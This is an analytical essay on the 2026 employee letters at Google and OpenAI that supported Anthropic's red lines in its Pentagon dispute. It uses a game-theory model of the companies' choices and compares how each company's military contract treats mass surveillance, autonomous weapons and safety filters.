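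*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. So roughly three quarters of those signatories had signed in the first three days, while the ultimatum was in the news. TechRadar's undated article *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the total at almost a thousand.

The signatories were a small fraction of each company's workforce. Google had about 187,000 employees, and 573 of them signed, or roughly one in 330. Even if all of the nearly 900 signatories had worked at Google, they would have been less than half a percent of its staff. OpenAI had somewhere between 4,500 and 10,000 employees, so its 93 signatories were about 1 to 2 percent. By comparison, one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven petition, and 96 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board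 dismissed Altman.

The comparison with Maven is a little unfair to the later letter. The Maven petition circulated for two months, and Google had since shown it would fire protesters. Total headcount also includes many thousands of people in sales, advertising and administration who have nothing to do with Gemini. A few hundred signatures from DeepMind would worry management far more than the same number spread over the whole company, but the published totals do not show how many signers work there. A petition to Jeff Dean that week came only from Google's AI staff, so it gives a better idea of their opinion.

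OpenAI's signatures doubled between Friday and Saturday, and Altman announced his deal with the Pentagon in between. Google's more than tripled over the same two days without any deal at Google, so news coverage may explain most of the growth at both companies. Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, a second-hand account of a report in The Atlantic, places the letter after the deal, but Axios had counted signatures the evening before.

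### Each company's fear of the other

The organisers wrote that, in its negotiations, the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They thought this could work only while employees at each company did not know where the others stood, so the letter was meant to create "shared understanding".

Hegseth reportedly told Amodei that no other vendor had raised such concerns. The remark gave the signers some grounds to suspect that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, since it would make any company feel alone. But the Pentagon may not have intended this. It was negotiating with four developers at once, as large buyers often do, and that alone can make each supplier worry about losing the contract to another.

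A simple game shows when the organisers' remedy could work. Suppose there are only two companies, and each must accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below, invented for illustration, measure how good the result is for the company making the choice.

| The company's choice | Its rival refuses | Its rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | 0 |
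| Accept | 2 | 1 |

If both companies refuse, the Pentagon has nobody else to buy from and must offer better terms. That was plausible in February. A defence official had told Axios, in remarks quoted by Lee, that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". A company that refuses alone loses the business and faces government punishment, which could be severe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, told Business Insider that Anthropic could be "quasi-nationalized" or driven out of business. A company that accepts alone wins the contract, but on terms it dislikes. If both accept, they share the contracts and neither keeps its limits.

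Let *p* be the probability that the rival refuses. Refusing is worth 3*p* on average, because it yields 3 when the rival refuses and nothing otherwise. Accepting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Refusing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which happens when *p* is greater than one half.

An executive who gives the rival a 40 percent chance of refusing should therefore accept, because accepting has an expected payoff of 1.4 and refusing 1.2. At 60 percent, the same executive should refuse, because refusing has an expected payoff of 1.8 and accepting 1.6. Only the estimate of what the rival will do has changed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both companies would like to refuse together, and each will refuse if it is confident enough that the other will, so a letter that raises this confidence can change the result.

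Now suppose that accepting while the rival refuses is worth 4 instead of 2, because the company that accepts gets all the Pentagon's business and its gratitude. Accepting is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always exactly 1 more than refusing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both companies accept and end up with 1 each, although both would have had 3 by refusing. Reassuring a company that its rival will refuse doesn't help, because the company could then get the whole contract by accepting.

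The confidence required rises quickly between these cases. If accepting alone is worth 2.5, refusing makes sense only if a company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also refuse. If accepting alone is worth 3 or more, refusing is never the better choice, however confident the company is.

### Which version fits

OpenAI's decision is the best evidence that the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. By the evening of 26 February, Altman knew that one important rival, Anthropic, had refused. In an assurance game, his best reply would have been to refuse too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. OpenAI instead announced its deal the next day, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

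The game is not a perfect fit, because there were more than two companies. Altman did not know what Google would do, and xAI had already accepted. He had also just watched the government punish Anthropic, and may have concluded that if two companies refused together, both would be punished, an outcome worth much less than 3. OpenAI maintained that its contract protected both red lines. If so, it had not accepted in the sense of the game, though Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

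xAI's earlier agreement weakened the organisers' plan before many people had signed. Once the Pentagon had one willing supplier of a large model, a joint refusal by Google and OpenAI could no longer leave it without any. If this reduced the value of refusing together from 3 to 2, refusing could never be the better choice, even with the milder numbers in the table. The letter was addressed to two companies that might hesitate, and there was a third that did not. The parody makes much the same point with its imaginary signatories at Palantir and Anduril, who are "thrilled to help by removing solidarity from the equation".

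Google's decision is less informative because two of its competitors had already accepted when it signed in late April, two months after OpenAI. In both versions of the game, a company whose rival has accepted gets a payoff of 1 if it accepts too and 0 if it refuses. The delay might mean that Google's managers were less eager than Altman, or just that negotiations took longer.

The signatures also did not show executives what rival companies would do. Altman could see that several hundred Google employees opposed a deal, but Pichai and his managers would decide whether to sign one. Altman's own statement on Friday was more relevant evidence for Google, but it was poor evidence, because a Google executive who took it as a promise to refuse a deal would have been wrong within a day. According to Hvylya, Altman was already negotiating with the Pentagon when he declared his support for Anthropic's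 limits. He did not entirely hide this from his staff. *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, published by The Decoder, reports that he told them OpenAI was working on its own contract with the same safeguards and hoped to find a solution for other companies too.

The companies' leaders still criticized each other. Nolan reported that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of "straight up lies". Altman replied, without naming Amodei, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

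Employees can still change the result of a prisoner's dilemma by making accepting less attractive. Suppose any company that accepts also suffers departures, bad publicity and cancelled subscriptions. In the version where accepting alone yields 4, refusing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once those losses exceed 1. There were signs of such losses at OpenAI. Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* reports that current and former employees criticised the agreement on social media and that a surge of people uninstalled ChatGPT over the following weekend. But the reaction came after the deal. Before Friday, Altman could only guess how angry his staff and customers would be, and the 47 OpenAI signatures he could see by then would not have alarmed him much.

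### Letters from other employee groups

Early on the Friday of the deadline, a coalition of unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published its own statement. Bloomberg reported the two letters together, though they had little in common beyond support for Anthropic's refusal. The second was signed by organisations rather than individuals. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026) lists seven: the group itself, the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union, the Amazon Labor Union, the Google DeepMind branch of the British union United Tech and Allied Workers, and two campaigns against cloud contracts with Israel, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid. The seven had never issued a joint statement before.

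The coalition asked for much more than Google's and OpenAI's employees had. It wanted executives at all three companies to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and tell workers about their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its two immigration agencies, Customs and Border Protection and ICE. It wanted the companies to refuse the Pentagon even when the contract belonged to an AI developer they had invested in, as Amazon had in Anthropic and Microsoft had in OpenAI. It also called on Congress to ban the use of AI for violence and mass surveillance.

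"We Will Not Be Divided" also differed in tone from the coalition's statement. It treated executives as people who were already doing the right thing and needed support, while the coalition accused them of being "already complicit" in atrocities and war crimes and expected them to give in. The coalition's approach suited activists who had spent years fighting Google and Amazon over Project Nimbus and had no reason to flatter management. But an engineer who objected to autonomous weapons and approved of the rest of Google's government work would have found the coalition's statement hard to sign.

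The Alphabet Workers Union went further in a separate statement the same day. Its board said tech workers were united in believing that their employers "should not be in the business of war", reviving the language of the Maven petition. Judging by the 2020 survey of AI professionals, the board exaggerated this unity. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) also claimed that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon "all AI safety guardrails", but the dispute was over two. It urged worried employees to join the union, arguing that only an organised workforce could stop Google from giving in.

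In *Thems The Brakes*, an article for Futurism, Wilkins writes that the coalition represents more than 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That number can't be compared with the 900 signatures, because it counts everyone the organisations represent, whether or not they had heard of the statement. Most members of the Communications Workers of America work in other industries, such as telecommunications, and the coalition did not claim to represent anyone at OpenAI.

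After the designation, a third letter circulated among founders, engineers, investors and executives. Its signers asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and Congress to review whether such powers should apply to American firms, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. They asked nothing of any AI company. They argued that the government should not retaliate against a company for declining a change to its contract, a position that people with no objection to autonomous weapons could share. In *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter appealed for more signatures, especially from people at Anthropic's leading competitors. The supporter did not expect the letter alone to move the Pentagon, but hoped it would add to the pressure on members of Congress.

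On 30 March, six of the employee groups, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, also issued a statement about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress was preparing to renew. They objected that federal agencies could buy personal information from data brokers without a warrant, and warned that AI would let the government search it on a scale no human workforce could manage. They asked technology workers and their managers to lobby for an end to these purchases and for a ban on AI in mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

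## The employees' demands and the wording of military contracts

Almost everyone who signed a letter in 2026 wanted to keep AI out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They disagreed about how much a company had to refuse in order to do that. Executives could accept the modest demands more easily, but these depended on the exact wording of contracts that most employees had never seen.

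### From two red lines to no military work

The smallest demand was that Google and OpenAI keep to Anthropic's two red lines. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked for this, and so did the petition that Google's AI staff sent that week to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Turner, who wrote the petition, matched its wording to Anthropic's limits, which protected only Americans from surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he regrets making "too small of an ask", because he had made concessions before any negotiation began.

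Some employees mainly wanted to know what their company had agreed to. Google never announced its April deal internally, and staff learned of it from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees should use "the little leverage that exists" to get a commitment to more transparency. Publishing the terms would not have restricted the Pentagon, but until a company publishes them, its employees cannot tell whether a red line is still in the final contract.

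Turner also proposed a permanent committee inside Google to examine government contracts, and a neutral outside auditor to check how customers used the models. The 2024 DeepMind letter had asked for a stronger body, one that could prevent military use.

The 600 or more employees who wrote to Pichai in April wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which would have ruled out even harmless uses, such as translating documents on a secret network. But checking whether a company has a classified contract is much easier than checking what officers do with a model on a network the company cannot see. Turner thought the letter set the wrong limit, but he signed it because he preferred that limit to none.

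The Alphabet Workers Union raised the broadest objection. It opposed "the business of war", which seems to include even unclassified military work, such as Google's service on GenAI.mil.

### How a demand becomes a binding term

Employees are not parties to their company's military contracts, so they cannot enforce them. For an employee demand to take effect in a contract, the company has to adopt it and the Pentagon has to accept it. Lawyers then have to write it as a binding obligation, define its terms, and give someone the means to detect a breach. The company also needs a remedy that works before the breach causes harm.

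Tillipman (2026), who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, explained in *Military AI Policy by Contract* why remedies are the weak point. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to the government's actions usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was instead an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the main procurement rules, in which a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not disclose which kind it had signed. A supplier may also be unable to walk away, since Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

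By late April, Google and OpenAI both said they had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). But they had written those red lines into their contracts very differently.

### OpenAI's deal and its revision

Altman told his staff on 26 February that he wanted a contract covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. He announced a deal the next day.

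On 28 February OpenAI published some of the agreement's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules. The clauses also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but added "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon had therefore promised little beyond what the law and its own policies already required.

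The deal immediately drew public questions from OpenAI employees and led customers to cancel their accounts and move to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new kinds of legal surveillance that AI might make possible, TechRadar reports. Altman conceded that he had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

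He went back to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and on Monday 2 March he posted two additional clauses on X. Nobody had formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change a day later. The text that OpenAI published has these provisions:

- Consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to carry out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".
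- The Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI did not quote a clause to that effect. Altman left the permission for all lawful purposes and the wording on weapons unchanged. At a staff meeting that week, he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

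The new clauses were a gain for the critics. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass surveillance. But Tillipman thought the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might reduce the first clause to a promise to obey the law as the Pentagon interprets it. She also warned that the word "intentionally" might exempt information on Americans that an agency gathers as a by-product of another task.

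OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting its own rules. Those words do not appear in the clauses it published, although the weapons clause gives the date of the Pentagon directive it cites. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers' research into national security law, points out that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. Even without changes, the directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, which is less than requiring a person to approve each attack.

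### Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms

Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" whether or not the law allowed them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court quoted these phrases in September. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted similar-sounding limits from OpenAI, just after rejecting Anthropic's, because OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the government interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce its own.

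That distinction answered the Pentagon's objection to giving a supplier a veto. According to Fox News, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Google's April contract allows use for "any lawful governmental purpose". It adds that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the country or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used for" either. Bullock pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight can apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google has not even expressed disapproval of mass surveillance that a person supervises.

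The agreement also states that it does not give Google any right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. Bullock takes this to mean that Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the Pentagon from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. The Decoder reported that Google's public sector division described the contract as an extension of one from November and said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses.

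| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Uses within Anthropic's policy | All lawful purposes | Any lawful governmental purpose |
| Surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
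| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Stopping a use | Anthropic could object, but had no technical means | OpenAI says it can terminate for a breach | Google cannot veto lawful decisions |
| Safety filters | Anthropic shaped the model's behaviour in training | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help change them on request |
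| What the supplier sees in classified use | Nothing | OpenAI says its filters and cleared staff can check for breaches | Not disclosed; Turner believes nothing |

None of the companies has published a complete contract. Anthropic's wording comes from court papers, and Google's from a report by The Information. Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public than of Google's, and that the unseen parts might undermine its assurances. Definitions and clauses on remedies can change the meaning of a sentence that looks clear on its own.

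OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's, which is plausible when it comes to detecting breaches. Anthropic had the firmer prohibition but could not see whether anyone broke it. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around a model), and has staff with security clearances to oversee their use. If this works as described, OpenAI could catch a breach that Anthropic would have missed.

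According to The Next Web, Google provides access to Gemini on classified networks through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Some managers reassured staff that this was only API access. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside a government network with no link back to the company. If so, Google could not read the requests.

OpenAI's cloud-only deployment is a less convincing safeguard against autonomous weapons. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the device, which the agreement does not allow. But this argument does not address target selection, which Google's sentence at least mentions. A model in a data centre can still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

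Tillipman considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, but she asks which term would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the stack to give way. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected a competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

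The September appeal ruling made OpenAI's position riskier. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny the government its function, even with good intentions. A supplier whose filters refuse lawful requests seems to fit that description. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

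### An example with purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city from a data broker. The records have device numbers instead of names, but a phone that is at one address every night and at another every working day is easy to match to a person. The agency then has a language model write a profile of each resident, including where they worship, which clinics they visit and which protests they have attended.

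The agency would need a warrant to demand these records from a phone company. The Supreme Court established this for seven days of location history in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and extended the reasoning to shorter periods in June 2026. But according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the government holds that the rule covers only records it compels a company to produce, not those it buys. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that no independent court has ruled on that position. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

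The agency would still need a defence or foreign intelligence purpose. Just Security argues that officials can interpret this requirement very broadly, for example by citing an American group's alleged foreign ties. The government has traditionally taken "surveillance" to mean collecting information, not searching it later. Parnell could therefore call mass surveillance illegal while the Pentagon kept buying records in bulk, because the Pentagon does not count those purchases as mass surveillance.

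The agency would be breaching Anthropic's terms, because profiling a whole city is mass surveillance of Americans on any ordinary reading, whether or not it is lawful. The Atlantic reported that the February talks collapsed because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude for this kind of work, analysing bulk data such as Americans' search histories, movements and card transactions. On a classified network, though, Anthropic would not know about the profiles unless someone told it.

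OpenAI's original clauses would probably have allowed the project if the agency could name a foreign intelligence purpose. They did not mention purchased data, and they restricted monitoring no more than existing law did. The March amendment does mention purchased data. An agency that openly set out to profile a city's residents would struggle to deny that it was deliberately monitoring them.

The military would do better to describe the project as a search of the same records for foreign agents, because it could then call the information on everyone else incidental. Laperruque gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the military would have had the movements of nearly a million Americans without "intentionally" tracking any of them.

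The agency could also argue that analysing data it already owns is not surveillance, tracking or monitoring, since the published clauses do not define those words. Some residents might have no protection, because FISA's definition of a US person leaves out undocumented immigrants and most people on temporary visas. OpenAI's filters might detect thousands of requests for profiles, but the company would then have to prove a breach or block something its customer considered lawful.

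Google would be in the weakest position. The agency "should not" use Gemini for the project, but Google cannot veto the purchase or the analysis if both are lawful. If Gemini refused to write the profiles, Google would, on Bullock's reading, have to help remove the refusal.

### Turner's framework

Even a well-drafted limit lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. An article in Tech Policy Press made this criticism of Anthropic, whose red lines a new chief executive or board could quietly revise. Google had already dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. In March 2026, Turner tried to address both problems in a 25-page proposal that he wrote during his holidays. He later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed drafts, and he used a language model to help with the legal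 wording.

The framework has two red lines, which Turner calls standards. The first requires human control over each decision to use force. A named person must form an independent judgement about the target, so a system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate would not meet the standard even if an officer approved each one. Defences that shoot down incoming missiles are exempt.

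The second standard forbids using bulk data, expressly including data from brokers, to profile people who are not already individual subjects of an investigation. For citizens, permanent residents and anyone else on US soil, the government would need a judge's order for each person. The agency in the example could therefore not profile the city, whatever it called the project. People abroad would have weaker protection, although the ban on untargeted profiling would still apply to them outside war zones.

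Turner also linked these limits to what the company can observe. Work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run where the company could monitor it and suspend the service. Customers on isolated networks would get only models built for a narrow task such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible and a one-year licence. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memoranda behind each intended use and decline any use that failed its standards.

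The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member Review Body to assess contracts. Four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one from a field such as law or ethics. The body could not block a contract, but if it found that a contract broke a standard, only the chief scientist or chief executive could let the contract go ahead, and they would have to explain the decision in writing.

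Each year the Review Body would tell all employees working on the relevant AI systems how many times leaders had overruled it. Leaders could abolish the body, but only after giving those employees 30 days' notice and disclosing its unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened to Google's 2018 principles. The yearly report would give only the number of times the body was overruled, not the reasons, because the findings would be legally privileged. He argued that privilege would also help the company, because it could withhold the findings from people suing it but use them in court to show that it had been careful.

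Turner made several concessions to the sales side. Most contracts, such as those for logistics, could start before any review. He describes the delay for sensitive contracts as capped at ten days, but the text allows the Review Body ten working days after receiving complete documents, and lets it extend the review by up to ten more. He also included provisions he expected to bargain away, such as the right to take a dispute to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

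Hassabis had referred Turner to policy staff, but Google signed its deal before they had evaluated the framework. The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected it anyway, since Hegseth wanted models without usage constraints set by suppliers. Turner agrees, and accepts that xAI would still have supplied its model, but he argues that Google could have walked away once the Pentagon refused. He thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a refusal by a company of its size would have emboldened the industry.

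This objection applies to only part of the proposed framework. Google needed the Pentagon's consent for monitoring, audits and limits on use, and refusing a deal over those terms would have exposed it to the punishment Anthropic received. But it could have set up a committee and told staff how often executives overruled it without anyone's consent. Even if Google had signed the same contract in April, it could have recorded that it did so against the committee's advice, and its employees would have been better informed.

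## The arguments about civil liberties, weapons and advanced AI

Employees who wanted the same contract clause often had different reasons for it. An engineer who expects Gemini to misidentify targets may be satisfied once a person checks its work, but a colleague who objects to the war will not be. Both could sign "We Will Not Be Divided", even though their arguments lead to different demands and have different weaknesses.

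### Surveillance without analysts

To watch its whole population, a government needs information about everyone and people to read it. Many employees believed that the shortage of readers had protected the public at least as much as the law had, and that AI was ending that shortage. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner reproduces a message he posted to colleagues in February, in which he said that mass surveillance with AI was legal because nobody had AI in mind when the surveillance laws were written. Amodei made a similar point to CBS, saying that bulk analysis of Americans' data was not illegal but "just never useful before the era of AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

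To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator needs four hours to identify the owner of an unnamed phone and write a page about that person. Doing this for a city of a million people would take four million hours, or about 2,000 investigators working for a year. At $100,000 each, the total would be $200 million. A model that did the job for 50 cents a person would cost $500,000, and the agency would not have to find 2,000 people willing to do it. The real saving is uncertain, but ARI, a US advocacy group, cites research in which AI took seconds to do matching that would take a dedicated investigator hours.

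The fullest evidence for the argument is in the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), an amicus brief that two civil liberties groups filed in support of Anthropic on 16 March. Amicus briefs let outsiders to a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. This one showed that the government already has much of the data. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. Five parts of the Pentagon had bought access to records that can reveal people's web browsing. Even the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies had admitted that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives".

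The law limits government surveillance less than most people would expect. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from phone and internet companies, but not what it can buy from data brokers. Officials have also stretched the laws that do apply. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government had secretly decided that all of them were relevant, because a few might be useful.

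Turner worries more about profiling than about the gathering of data. He uses "profiling" to mean drawing conclusions from the data, such as whether a person dislikes the government. The government usually counts only the gathering as surveillance.

The evidence about data and law is strong, but it is less clear how much one company's refusal would change. The Guardian argued, in an article JBizNews republished as *How the FBI can conduct mass surveillance*, that remarks by the FBI's director, Kash Patel, showed the authorities could already surveil citizens on a large scale without help from AI firms. According to the ACLU, border officials already use a predictive program to flag drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. An agency that cannot use Claude can also ask for Grok. The argument therefore supports a new law more strongly than a supplier's red line, although a red line may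 be the only limit until Congress acts.

### Unreliable models and reliable ones

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

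Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can choose targets, because most of the objects a weapon's sensors detect are not targets. Suppose a drone's camera picks out 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and a model classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 99 of the military vehicles as military, but it will also mistakenly flag 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so half of the vehicles on its target list will be civilian. These numbers are invented too, but the problem arises whenever real targets are rare.

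A person who checked the list and caught nine in ten of the mistakes would still miss about ten civilian vehicles. That would be a large improvement, but it depends on careful checking. According to the ACLU, US police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches. Officers made those arrests, so human involvement did not prevent the errors.

Better models would change the result. A model that classified 99.99 percent of civilian vehicles correctly would mistakenly flag about one in 10,000. Soldiers also misidentify targets, and if they did so more often than the model, an argument based only on reliability would favour using the model. Anyone who relies on that argument has to accept that it may one day support the opposite conclusion, and Amodei apparently does.

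Other opponents would object even to a weapon that never missed. The executives who signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge in 2018 agreed that the decision to take a life "should never be delegated to a machine", because somebody has to be answerable for it. They also feared that removing the risk and difficulty of killing would make it more common. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, similarly told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In an interview for Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), she argued that the greatest danger may come when AI works exactly as its makers intended. From her point of view, Amodei's offer to improve the models' reliability would have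 made things worse.

It is hard to judge how soon any of this will matter for language models. Turner points out that the Pentagon, despite its spokesman's denials, asked in 2026 for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. The request shows that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons of some kind, but not that it plans to have Gemini or Claude control them.

### Punishment for stated limits

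Employees could also defend Anthropic without deciding who was right about surveillance or weapons. Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026) reports that more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the court in March that the designation was "an improper and arbitrary use of power". They argued that a company takes part in a political debate when it publicly explains what its product should not do, and that the government may not punish it for that. They also argued that if the government gets away with it once, every other supplier will learn to keep quiet.

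Groups that agree on little else supported this argument. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic in June. TechNet and other trade associations filed their own brief on behalf of what they called the entire technology sector.

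The free speech argument depends on what the officials were punishing. A supplier that rejects a contract term is bargaining, and the customer is free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon can say that it reacted to the bargaining and not to Amodei's public statements. Anthropic's supporters answer that the punishment went far beyond the loss of a contract, and Judge Lin agreed that it was retaliation for speech.

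The argument about other suppliers would hold even if no speech were involved. Turner used it when he urged Google's lawyers to support Anthropic in court, writing that if Google let the threat stand, the government could use it against Google in every future negotiation. The argument appeals to a company's self-interest, so people can accept it without agreeing about ethics. But it can also persuade a company to give in, since signing is the surest way to avoid Anthropic's treatment.

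A right to state limits also doesn't establish what a company should refuse. It protects Anthropic when it sets limits and xAI when it sets none. So an employee who wanted Google to turn down the Pentagon needed another argument too.

### Terms that outlast the model

Some signatories worried more about future models than about those of 2026. They expected transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and saw the Pentagon's contracts as a rehearsal for it. Turner thought the contract talks were the first prominent negotiations over limits on the military use of modern generative AI, and that any concessions the companies made would set a precedent.

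The wording of the contracts gives this some support. "Any lawful use" describes what the customer may do, regardless of the model's capabilities. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, so officials could apply terms written for one year's Gemini to a much more capable version the next. The terms also spread quickly. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to contracts similar to Google's, Fortune (2026) reported. A company that wants stricter terms in 2028 will have to explain why it cannot accept what these companies accepted.

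Precedents in this industry have not held very well, though. Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. A later government could write limits back into the contracts, and companies might find it easier to ask for them once the dispute with Anthropic has faded. But restoring a limit would be harder than dropping Google's pledge was, because a supplier needs the Pentagon's agreement and Google could act alone.

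The more alarming argument is about who would control such systems. A leader who wants to spy on opponents or fire on a crowd needs other people to do it, and those people can refuse orders or leak them. In the example of the city, the agency had to employ 2,000 investigators, any of whom might have gone to a newspaper. If AI does their work, a few people at the top could hold on to power with far less cooperation. Amodei described part of this danger in a January essay that the ACLU quotes, warning that AI could find "pockets of disloyalty" early enough for a government to crush them.

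For that to happen, the models would need to be good enough to replace most of the people involved, and they would have to obey. Courts, elections and rival politicians would also have to fail. A usage policy in a contract is weak protection against a leader who is willing to break the law, since such a leader would ignore it on a network that the supplier cannot see.

Which requests a model refuses may therefore matter more than the contract's wording. A system trained not to compile lists of dissidents would work a little like a clerk who refuses to compile them. On this view, Google's most worrying concession was its promise to help change Gemini's safety settings when the government asks.

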